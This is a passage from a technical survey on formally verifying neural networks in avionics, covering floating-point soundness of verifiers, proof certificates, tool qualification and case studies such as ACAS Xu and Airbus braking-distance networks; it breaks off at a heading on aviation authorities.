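The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once on each of the five implementations. A fast convolution method for graphics processors that has larger rounding errors than the others accounted for 32 of the 82. Because Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, the success rate does not estimate how often a proof would fail in service. The successful attacks still show that some of MIPVerify's robustness claims were false for the programs that ran the network.

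CROWN, a less precise method, did better here. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. Loose bounds don't always provide this margin. Jia and Rinard also built a network in which one neuron stays off in exact arithmetic, but with no margin for error. CROWN proved the network robust, but on all five implementations they found inputs for which rounding errors switched the neuron on and changed the classification.

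A proof can allow for rounding error by claiming slightly less than was proved, for example robustness to changes of 0.09999 after proving it for 0.1, but only if the allowance comes from a calculated bound on that error. Jia and Rinard reject simply picking a small allowance, because nobody has shown that it is large enough.

### The same network on different machines

A careful static analysis rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up to account for its own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds can still exclude the device's actual output. They distinguish theoretical soundness, correctly bounding the exact result, from practical soundness, bounding whatever the device computes.

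One of their constructions adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴, then subtracts 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic this order gives 512 with no rounding, so an interval analysis that follows it reports the range [512, 512]. If a device starts with 2²⁴ instead, each one is rounded away as it is added, and the final result is 0. The analysis bounded the exact sum correctly, but its range excludes the 0 that a real device can return.

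Szász and colleagues used sums like this as hidden triggers that make a digit classifier give wrong answers under some conditions and behave normally under others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at a time.

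Szász and colleagues then tried ten configurations of eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly, RefineZono and β-CROWN. All ten missed a trigger that depends on numerical precision and the hardest of three triggers that depend on the order of addition, although that hardest trigger never fired in any of the eight computing environments in the study. All ten caught the easiest of the three, and some caught the intermediate one. The researchers attribute the intermediate detections to luck because no theorem guarantees them.

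Only an attacker who controls the weights can plant such a trigger, so the threat matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier. A manufacturer that trains its own network still needs to know which computation its proof covers. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound in practice if it follows the device's fixed order of operations, precision and rounding rules. A single-threaded program on an ordinary processor can meet this condition fairly easily, but it is much harder on a graphics processor, which may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

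### What sound rounding costs

Jia and Rinard considered solving the mixed-integer problem with exact fractions, but expected this to be too slow. The answer would also be valid only for a device that computes exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that does. They thought it more practical to round every step of the verifier's calculation in the safe direction and to account for the device's errors. Such a proof depends on how the device computes each layer, so they want tool builders to state which implementations their proofs cover.

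*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a version of this remedy that starts from a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the small network, the constant for y is 2, so moving the input by a distance of 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2. Since y = 1 at (0.5, 0.25), y is at most 1.2 anywhere within 0.1 of that point. Computing this bound takes one multiplication and one addition, but the bound holds only in exact arithmetic.

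A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray instead calculates a bound, δ, on how far the device's output can be from the exact output anywhere in the region. In the small network, the device outputs 1, so the exact output for the same input is at most 1 + δ. The exact output elsewhere in the region is then at most 1.2 + δ, and the device's output is at most 1.2 + 2δ.

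To test whether this extra term matters, Murray attacked a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Some of its certificates still failed for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The search stopped after finding 30 failures for each of three image classifiers, but these involved input changes of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances normally used to test these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no failure on any certified test image.

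Murray then added a constant of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the allowed distance that the network classified differently. After making the same change to the colour-image classifier, Murray found 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor danger for networks trained in good faith, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from rigged ones.

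Murray's method rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It rejected few valid certificates on every network tested except the colour-image classifier, where Murray recovered most of the lost certificates by measuring a 64-bit run of the network before deployment. The method covers fully connected networks with activations that introduce no rounding of their own, such as ReLU, but does not yet cover sigmoid or tanh.

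Other ways of accounting for rounding can lose far more certificates. Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knew of that accounts for rounding and can handle networks of this size. At 32 bits, ERAN's analysis for graphics processors certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers. Murray then lowered ERAN's allowance for rounding below what soundness requires, and ERAN still lost most of its certificates on three of them. Murray developed the method being compared with ERAN, but the results suggest that the loss depends more on how the analysis bounds the error than on rounding itself.

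### Can anyone check the verifier?

Verifiers, like other large programs, have bugs. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports of occasional wrong results from Reluplex and MIPVerify. Szász and colleagues also tried an older attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits rounding inside the verifier's solver. It fooled three of the eight configurations that returned a result, all of which use an optimisation solver.

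An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but can check a proof only if the verifier records its reasoning. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this recording to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou splits a problem into cases and looks for a contradiction in each. The record, called a proof certificate, is a tree of these cases with a short piece of arithmetic at the end of every branch.

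To prove that y ≤ 2.5 on the small network, the solver assumes y > 2.5 and checks the same three cases as Reluplex. In the case where neither z₁ nor z₂ is negative, the equations are y = a₁ + a₂, a₁ = z₁, a₂ = z₂, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Adding all five gives y = 2x₁. Since x₁ is at most 1, this contradicts y > 2.5. The certificate only has to store the multiplier applied to each equation before adding, which here is always 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

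The checker is a separate program that does no searching. It checks that every split covers both signs of a ReLU's input, then combines the equations using the stored multipliers and checks that the result is a contradiction. Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds before reaching one contradiction, and a certificate that recorded every step would be enormous. Isac and colleagues instead store two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and overwrite a list when its bound improves.

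Isac and colleagues tested proof checking on 180 collision-avoidance queries, of which Marabou reported 113 as proved. The certificates contained 1.46 million final cases. The checker rejected 77 of them, so 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. The rejected cases were then given to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's conclusions were therefore right in those cases, although its proofs of them were wrong. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than finding them.

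The 5.7% probably understates the overhead, because Isac and colleagues switched off several bound-tightening procedures that could not yet produce proofs. The certificates also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, so a mistake there could go unnoticed. A certificate that passes proves the property only for exact arithmetic, so the device's rounding needs separate treatment.

A static analysis has no search to record, but an engineer can check its rules. Take the upper line for an unstable ReLU. The rule is sound if no values satisfy

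l < 0 < u, l ≤ z ≤ u and max(0, z) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

An SMT solver can search for such values, and if it shows that there are none, it has proved the rule for every l and u. A check like this could catch the mistake Sotoudeh and Thakur found, where a method that is sound for ReLU fails for leaky ReLU. It would not catch a typo in the program that applies the rule.

Murray's certifier has the same weakness. Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step, has verified the theory, but the certificates come from a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified. Murray developed the proof with generative AI, which matters little for steps that Rocq checks, and personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

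Aviation deals with this problem through tool qualification, in which an applicant provides evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its output to replace a required check. The standard for it is DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator could introduce an error into the flight software, so it needs TQL-1 if the software is at design assurance level A. A verifier can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so it normally needs only TQL-5. For software at levels A and B, it needs TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its results to justify dropping other checks.

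A tool needs no qualification if the applicant verifies its output by other means. In principle, an applicant could therefore use an unqualified solver that produces certificates and qualify only the checker, which is a much smaller program.

### How avionics developers combine their tools

DO-178C requires developers to verify each stage against the one before it, from requirements through design and source code to the program that runs on the aircraft. They have traditionally done this with reviews and large test campaigns, which Urban and Miné report account for more than half the cost of developing avionics software. The formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets developers use sound formal analysis for some of this work. But a result about source code counts for the compiled binary only if the developer also justifies the compilation.

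Urban and Miné describe a set of tools that avionics developers use, or are considering, for C programs. Airbus is a long-standing user of several of them. No single tool takes a program from its specification to its binary, and each takes something for granted:

| Tool | What it establishes | What it takes for granted | What covers this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | A C function meets its written contract | Valid pointers, no aliasing, no overflow | Astrée |
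| Astrée | The C program has no run-time errors | The binary behaves like the source | CompCert |
| Fluctuat | Rounding errors in numerical C code stay within bounds | The binary behaves like the source | CompCert |
| CompCert | The binary behaves like the source | The source has no undefined behaviour | Astrée |
| aiT and StackAnalyzer | The binary stays within its limits on time and stack memory | An accurate model of the processor | Evidence about the hardware |

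Frama-C works on one function at a time. The developer writes a contract that states what can be assumed about the function's inputs and what must be true of its outputs. Frama-C turns the contract and the code into logical conditions. In the practice Urban and Miné describe, a solver proves 95% of these conditions automatically, and developers have to help with the rest. To keep the conditions simple, Frama-C assumes that pointers are valid, arithmetic does not overflow, and no two pointers refer to the same memory (aliasing).

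Astrée checks such assumptions across the whole program. It has no specification of what each function should compute, so it can't replace the contracts.

CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the binary behaves like the source. The proof does not cover source code with undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C standard permits any result, but Astrée rules these out. The results from Frama-C, Astrée and Fluctuat, which concern the source, therefore also hold for the binary. This argument is not circular, because Astrée's proof about the source does not depend on the compiler.

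Suppose a C version of the small network stores two weights for a neuron, but the loop that reads them runs three times. Frama-C could prove that the function meets its contract by assuming that all three reads are valid. CompCert would compile the program, but its guarantee would not apply, because reading past the end of an array is undefined behaviour. Frama-C's proof and CompCert's theorem would both be valid, but neither would limit what the program might do. Astrée would expose the error by raising an alarm at the third read.

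Timing tools have to analyze the binary, because execution time depends on the instructions the processor actually runs. They calculate an upper limit on the worst-case execution time, which holds if their model of the processor is correct. Developers still test on the target hardware, because none of these tools can detect a faulty sensor or a badly connected circuit board.

Each tool here is used for a different question, whereas the verifiers in earlier sections apply several methods to a single question about a network. The results can be combined because each tool's assumptions are stated precisely enough for another tool to check.

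### Turning a network into code

DO-178C does not fit learned models well, but a trained network can become ordinary C code, mostly loops that multiply and add. ONNX, a common file format for networks, records the layers and weights but does not fix the order of the arithmetic, so the code generator chooses it. Two open-source generators, onnx2c and keras2c, produce plain C for small processors. ACETONE, a generator from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, targets safety-critical systems and aims for C code whose worst-case execution time can be calculated in advance.

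If the compiler keeps the order of operations in the generated C code, the program performs one fixed sequence of roundings, which is the condition Szász and colleagues set for practical soundness. The program can still behave differently from the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a number just above 15.

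Manino and colleagues also translated properties from VNN-COMP into C. Verifiers had already found counterexamples to 208 of these properties. For two of them, none of the counterexamples broke the property in the C version. An engineer should therefore run a counterexample on the installed code before concluding that the product has a fault.

Quantisation can remove this difference by restricting a network's numbers to a fixed grid. If the inputs of the small network are all multiples of 1/256, then so are z₁, z₂, a₁, a₂ and y. A 32-bit number can store each value exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 covers the whole square, including the grid points, so it applies to the device with no allowance for rounding.

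For fractional weights, Jia and Rinard suggest making every activation a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. The exact result of each weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the device's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. They did not test this. Quantisation also changes the function the network computes, so the applicant has to verify the quantised network, not the original.

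### Running software verifiers on network code

Another approach is to skip the mathematical model and give the C code directly to a software verifier, which already understands floating-point arithmetic. To test this, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program includes a property, and 450 of the properties are true and 462 false. Manino and colleagues established most of the answers in advance, either by construction or by trying every possible 32-bit input. They ran the 2024 versions of eight tools, with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time per program:

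| Tool | Correct answers | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly. Nearly all the incorrect answers were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not make an unsafe program look safe. PeSCo's ten false proofs are more serious, and account for 29% of the 34 properties it reported as true.

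Size was the main obstacle. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 42% of the programs with a single layer of two to ten values. For the VNN-COMP control networks, which cover tasks such as formation flight and spacecraft docking, the average was 3%, and only CBMC gave any correct answers. No tool answered any question about the networks that estimate how a system's state evolves, including one for ground-collision avoidance in F-16 aircraft. All of these networks have at most 512 neurons, a size that specialised network verifiers often handle easily.

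The C standard also does not fix exactly what mathematical functions such as the exponential return, so a tool may have to assume their results. Manino and colleagues supplied source code for these functions, which eliminated almost all of the incorrect answers from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs. But this gave the tools more code to analyse, and with one library CBMC's definite answers fell from 169 to 57. ReLU networks avoid this problem because ReLU needs only a comparison.

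The benchmark also exposed a serious bug in ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop. When they ran older versions of ESBMC, they found a sudden rise in false proofs around 2022 and 2023. The cause was a faulty implementation of one of its proof techniques, which went unnoticed until the first version of the benchmark appeared. ESBMC's incorrect answers then fell from 295 to zero. Progress has since been uneven, with the 2025 version answering 231 questions correctly and ten incorrectly, and the 2026 version answering 114 correctly and none incorrectly.

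These results are a good reason not to give a whole network to a software verifier. An applicant could instead divide the work, as avionics developers do for conventional code. For the small network with a limit of 2.5, the steps might be:

1. A network verifier proves that y ≤ 2.4 in exact arithmetic.
2. A rounding analysis proves that the C program's output is always within 0.1 of the exact output.
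3. Contracts for the C functions establish that they perform the operations assumed in the rounding analysis, using the same weights that the network verifier used.
4. A static analyser rules out run-time errors in the C program.
5. A verified compiler produces the binary, and a timing analysis confirms that it finishes within its limit.

Urban and Miné describe the last three steps only for conventional code, so applying them to neural networks is a plausible extension, not established practice. The third step may take the most human effort. Manino and colleagues cite work in which automatic tools could not prove two matrix-multiplication routines equivalent for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10. A deductive tool such as Frama-C can prove a loop correct for arrays of any size, but a person usually has to supply the loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop runs. The developer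 could write the invariant once for each kind of layer and reuse it for every network the generator produces. If these proofs cover everything in the generated code, the generator needs no qualification. Otherwise, for level A software, the applicant would need a generator qualified to TQL-1.

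## What has been proved about networks for aircraft?

Researchers have tried to verify prototype networks for collision avoidance, braking distance and component wear. They have also tried to verify two Boeing systems, one of which analyses camera images. The proofs generally assume exact arithmetic, so none covers installed flight software without the extra steps described in the previous section.

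| Network | Inputs | Size | What engineers tried to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 45 networks, 300 ReLUs each | Sensible advice in particular encounters |
| Airbus braking distance | 15 | 59 ReLUs | Worse brakes never shorten the estimate |
| Collins remaining useful life | 400 to 800 | 3 networks, 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | Estimates stay stable, and fall as wear increases |
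| Boeing object detector | 195,075 | About 100,000 neurons | Same label after tiny pixel changes |
| Boeing landing monitor | 8 | 256 ReLUs | Same warning after small changes in the aircraft's state |

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its original logic is a numeric table. According to *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020), the table takes up 2 GB, while the neural networks that approximate it take up 2.4 MB, which is small enough for older avionics.

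Each network takes as input the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ and speed v₁, and the aircraft's own speed v₀. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores five options: no alert, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains.

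Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex. One covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft:

if ρ ≥ 55,948 ft, v₀ ≥ 1,145 ft/s and v₁ ≤ 60 ft/s, then the score for "no alert" is at most 1,500.

Another covers an intruder that is close, directly ahead and approaching:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 ft, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₀ ≥ 980 ft/s and v₁ ≥ 960 ft/s, then "no alert" does not have the lowest score.

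In 2017 Reluplex proved the distant-intruder property for 41 of the 45 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tried, in an average of 11 minutes each. In the 2025 competition, the best tools settled such questions in under two minutes each.

Another property turned out to be a poor specification. It required that "no alert" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

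The proved properties are also much narrower than a claim that the aircraft will not collide. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass in under a second. A turn at that point could achieve very little, so the property mainly checks that the network is not badly wrong. It covers only about one forty-millionth of the network's input space by volume.

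A proof that two aircraft stay apart has to cover the whole encounter, because each advisory changes the aircraft's path and helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combines two kinds of analysis. Verifiers such as Reluplex bound the network's outputs to narrow down which advisories it could give, and a reachability method then works out every way the encounter could develop.

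With this method, Julian proved that networks inspired by the wider ACAS X family of systems were safe for either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres. This result is much closer to what an applicant needs than a property of a single advisory, but it assumes limits on how the aircraft move and how pilots respond. When Julian relaxed these limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe, although changes such as a lower penalty for alerting could restore the guarantee.

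### Braking distance

Engineers have numerical models that predict the distance an aircraft needs to stop, but these are too slow to run on board. A surrogate is a small network trained to imitate such a model. Engineers have fairly clear expectations, based on physics, of how the surrogate's output should behave.

The toy runway-overrun network that Urban analysed has six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. The proof described earlier used a combination of two abstract domains to show that the network always predicts a safe landing on a runway of length 2,500. Urban also used abstract interpretation to check a property that compares two runs of the network. On a runway of length 1,864, the decision to land or go around should not change when only the altitude changes:

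for all x and x′ that differ only in altitude, decision(x) = decision(x′).

A direct approach works backwards from each decision to the inputs that lead to it. With 12 ReLUs, this could mean following 4,096 combinations of signs. Urban's method reduces the work with a forward analysis:

1. Divide the input space into boxes, leaving altitude free to take any value in each box.
2. Run a static analysis on each box. If only one decision is possible, the property holds there.
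3. Otherwise, record which ReLUs are always on, always off or undetermined, and group the boxes that share a pattern.
4. Work backwards from each decision, splitting only the undetermined ReLUs. In Urban's example there are two of these, so four combinations remain.
5. Ignore altitude and check whether the inputs for "land" and "go around" overlap. An overlap may contain two landings that differ only in altitude but lead to different decisions.

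With small enough boxes, the combined domain could analyse the whole input space in about two seconds. Interval analysis covered only 76.9% of it, in about nine seconds. Smaller boxes don't always give tighter bounds. In one case DeepPoly bounded an output between −1,362 and 3,886 over the full region, but between −2,159 and 4,480 on a smaller part of it. This is probably because DeepPoly can use a different lower line for a ReLU when the ReLU's input range changes.

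The analysis found a counterexample for a heavy, fast aircraft on a hot day. Calculated from the published weights, the braking distance is about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.15 at the highest, where the aircraft overruns the runway by 0.15. But aircraft generally need more runway at higher altitudes, so the increase may be correct behaviour. Specifying whether the distance should increase or decrease with altitude would be more useful.

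Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, checked a rule of that kind on a network from an Airbus research project. The network has two hidden layers, with 30 and 29 ReLUs, and 15 inputs, of which 13 are discrete. Ten of the discrete inputs describe the state of the four brakes. Each brake is in one of five modes, which Airbus's experts ranked from best to worst as normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. The specification is that the estimated distance h should never get shorter when the brakes get worse:

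for all x and x′ that differ only in the brakes, if no brake is in better condition in x′ than in x, then h(x) ≤ h(x′).

Engineers call this monotonicity. For continuous inputs, a tool can check it through the sign of the network's slope. That test is too strict for discrete inputs, because the slope can have the wrong sign between two allowed values even though the values themselves are in the right order. Vidot instead put two copies of the network into one mixed-integer problem, one for each brake state, and divided the possible comparisons into cells. The solver answers up to two questions about each cell:

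1. Is there a pair of inputs for which worse brakes give a shorter distance, by more than a small tolerance? If not, the rule holds throughout the cell.
2. If there is, does any other pair obey the rule? If not, the rule fails throughout the cell. If so, the cell is mixed, and the next round splits it.

The cells where the rule fails at every point give a lower bound on the share of the space where it fails. Adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound.

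| Round | Cells in the full division | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop. Only mixed cells need another check, so the percentages imply that the solver examined about 940,000 cells in total, less than 1% of the number in the final division.

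The network therefore breaks the rule in between 1.39% and 1.61% of the comparisons, counting all cells equally. Some combinations of brake failures are far rarer than others, so the share of landings that would get a bad estimate may differ. The bounds also don't measure how large the errors are, since an estimate that is one metre too short counts the same as one that is 300 metres too short. Vidot suggested measuring the size of the violations as a next step.

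The map of where the rule fails may be more useful than the percentage. Vidot argues that a system could still be certifiable if it detects these conditions and switches to a conventional function. Designers have explored a similar idea for ACAS Xu, with the original table as the fallback. A later version of the study, *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024), suggests that future regulations may make this kind of monotonicity check mandatory.

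### Remaining useful life

Remaining useful life is an estimate of how much longer a part such as a bearing, pump or engine will last. Airlines can use it to plan maintenance, and an airborne version could tell pilots the condition of components during flight. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark that Collins Aerospace made from three networks that estimate remaining useful life. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also studied this kind of function in a joint project, ForMuLA, and concluded that formal methods can support some of EASA's learning-assurance objectives.

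The networks are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the input. They differ in the number of these filters and in the size of the input. The benchmark contains three kinds of property. Writing f for the estimated life and x₀ for a reading from the test data, they have roughly this form:

- Robustness: if a few of the inputs in x₀ change by at most a stated percentage, f changes by no more than an allowed amount.
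- Monotonicity: if x differs from x₀ only by a shift that indicates more wear, then f(x) ≤ f(x₀).
- Expected range: if certain inputs lie in stated ranges, then a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for stated limits a and b.

These rules come from engineering knowledge about wear. Sensor noise should not change the estimate of a bearing's remaining life much, and signs of more damage should not lengthen that estimate.

The monotonicity rule is much easier to check than Airbus's rule. Since x₀ is a known reading, f(x₀) is a known number, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network. But the proof covers only changes from that reading, whereas Vidot compared all the brake states across the whole input space.

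The robustness questions are also smaller than the number of inputs suggests. Each varies only 2 to 16 of several hundred inputs, by 5% to 40%, which helps explain why current tools do well on them. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN decided every question about these networks. Some of its answers may have been counterexamples, so this result does not show that the networks always obey the rules.

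According to Ladner and colleagues, Collins still says the benchmark is meant to give researchers a realistic avionics example. The competition results cover selected readings and ranges. They don't show that the estimates are accurate, since a network whose estimates are consistently 200 hours too high could pass the robustness and monotonicity checks.

### Boeing's object detector and landing monitor

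Boeing developed two networks for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues analysed both in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), using Venus, a complete verifier based on the mixed-integer encoding. To reduce the number of cases, Venus also splits the input region and looks for dependencies between ReLUs, such as one that can be on only if another is off.

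The object detector looks at colour images of 255 by 255 pixels and reports a vehicle, a person or a novel object. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people, then used pictures of airplanes to test whether it recognised something new. It had a false-alarm rate of 20% and an overall error rate of 30%. The specification was local robustness around an image x₀ that the network already classified correctly:

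for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, label(x) = label(x₀).

At first Venus could not even build the mixed-integer problem efficiently, because it ran out of memory or time. Kouvaros and colleagues rewrote the encoding to use the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small part of the previous layer. They then tested 20 images, with a limit of two hours for each:

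| Allowed change ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The successful proofs cover very small changes. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour, so neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network uses that scale, a change of 0.0001 or 0.001 is less than one level, so an ordinary 8-bit camera could not produce a different image within either limit, although resizing or other processing might. At 0.01, or about two levels, Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half the images. In one counterexample, the network misclassified a vehicle as a novel object.

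The landing monitor takes eight numbers as input rather than images. These are the two position coordinates, heading and speed of the landing aircraft, and the same four values for another vehicle. The network has two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs and estimates the probability of a collision. The system rejects the landing if this probability exceeds 0.75. Venus does not support the sigmoid used at the output, so Kouvaros and colleagues checked the sigmoid's input against ln 3 (about 1.10), the value at which its output is exactly 0.75. This avoided approximating the sigmoid.

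Venus checked whether the network stayed on the correct side of the threshold when every input could change by ε, using 50 simulated states that led to a collision and 50 that did not. All 50 safe states passed, even at the largest ε, 1.5. Of the collision states, 48 passed at an ε of 0.05 and 45 at 1.5. Each check took less than a second.

Some of the failures may not be errors. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that a large enough change to the inputs could turn a collision into a near miss, so the network should change its answer. When they varied one input at a time with ε = 1, changing the intruder's speed altered the decision for three of the 50 states, while changing each of the other inputs altered it for only one. A slower intruder might reach the aircraft's path too late to hit it. Local robustness does not make sense as a requirement when the correct answer can change within the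 region being checked.

A later study of another Boeing collision-avoidance network used more specific rules. Cofer (2023) reports that Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The study also found that the aircraft unintentionally failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Both results are much easier for an aviation engineer to interpret than a robustness radius.

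### Why camera images are harder to specify

Speed, brake condition and wear have physical meanings, so engineers can write rules about them before they train a network. But nobody can define "runway" in terms of pixels, so proofs about image networks usually cover only small changes to a labelled picture.

Limiting how much each pixel can change is a poor way to model small camera movements. If a camera tilts slightly, a sharp runway edge may move by one pixel and turn a black pixel white. A per-pixel limit large enough to allow this would also allow every possible image, and no useful classifier could be robust to that. Kouvaros and colleagues point to work on more realistic changes, including contrast, colour saturation and rotation.

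Changes in lighting are fairly easy to describe if they affect the whole image in the same way. Each pixel value pᵢ becomes

pᵢ′ = c·pᵢ + b,

where c sets the contrast and b the brightness. The original pixels are fixed numbers, so this is an extra linear layer with only two inputs, c and b. If the new values can fall outside the allowed range of 0 to 1, two ReLUs per pixel can cut them off:

ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), where t = c·pᵢ + b.

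A verifier can then check the whole image by splitting the ranges of two numbers instead of 195,075. One simple form of blur can similarly be described with a single number, s. If qᵢ is the pixel in a blurred copy of the image that corresponds to pᵢ, then (1 − s)·pᵢ + s·qᵢ gives a gradual blur as s goes from 0 to 1.

Rotation is harder because each rotated pixel's value comes from a changing mixture of neighbouring pixels and does not vary linearly with the angle. A verifier can bound each pixel's possible values over a small range of angles, then repeat this for the next range. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds but need more runs.

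Even an exact formula for one of these changes describes only an edited version of the original picture. A change in sunlight moves shadows and can cause glare, which a uniform change in brightness does not capture. When an aircraft banks, the camera sees parts of the scene that were outside the original frame. Proving that a network is robust to a five-degree rotation of a stored image therefore does not prove that it works when the aircraft banks five degrees.

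Another approach is to model how the camera produces images. *NNLander-VeriF* does this for aircraft landing, using the geometry of a perspective camera to calculate the image from the aircraft's position. It writes this calculation as a neural network and attaches it to the network that controls the aircraft, so the verifier can work with positions instead of pixels. This works for runway features whose shape and location engineers know, but camera geometry alone does not describe rain, glare or an unexpected vehicle on the runway.

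A learned image generator can include more visual detail. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) tests this on an emergency-braking system for a road vehicle. The generator takes the distance to the stopped vehicle and four other numbers that vary the image's appearance, and a controller chooses the braking force from the generated image. Joining several control steps into one large network gives tighter results than analysing each step separately, but α,β-CROWN becomes impractically slow on the combined network beyond three steps. The proof also covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes a wet road at night if the generator never produces one.

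For more realistic scenes, engineers still rely on simulation. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to follow a runway's centreline. They generated tests in the flight simulator X-Plane from a program describing a range of runway scenarios. The tests exposed several kinds of failure, and retraining on the results eliminated some of them and improved the system's overall performance. The tests covered much more realistic variation than the pixel-level proofs, but they only sampled the possible scenarios, so they could not rule out further failures.

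## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

Aviation authorities expect evidence about a neural network to come mainly from testing and from records of how the applicant built it. EASA treats formal proofs as a possible part of that evidence, but it does not yet accept networks at design assurance levels A and B. The FAA decides for each project what evidence to accept.

### Why conventional software assurance does not fit

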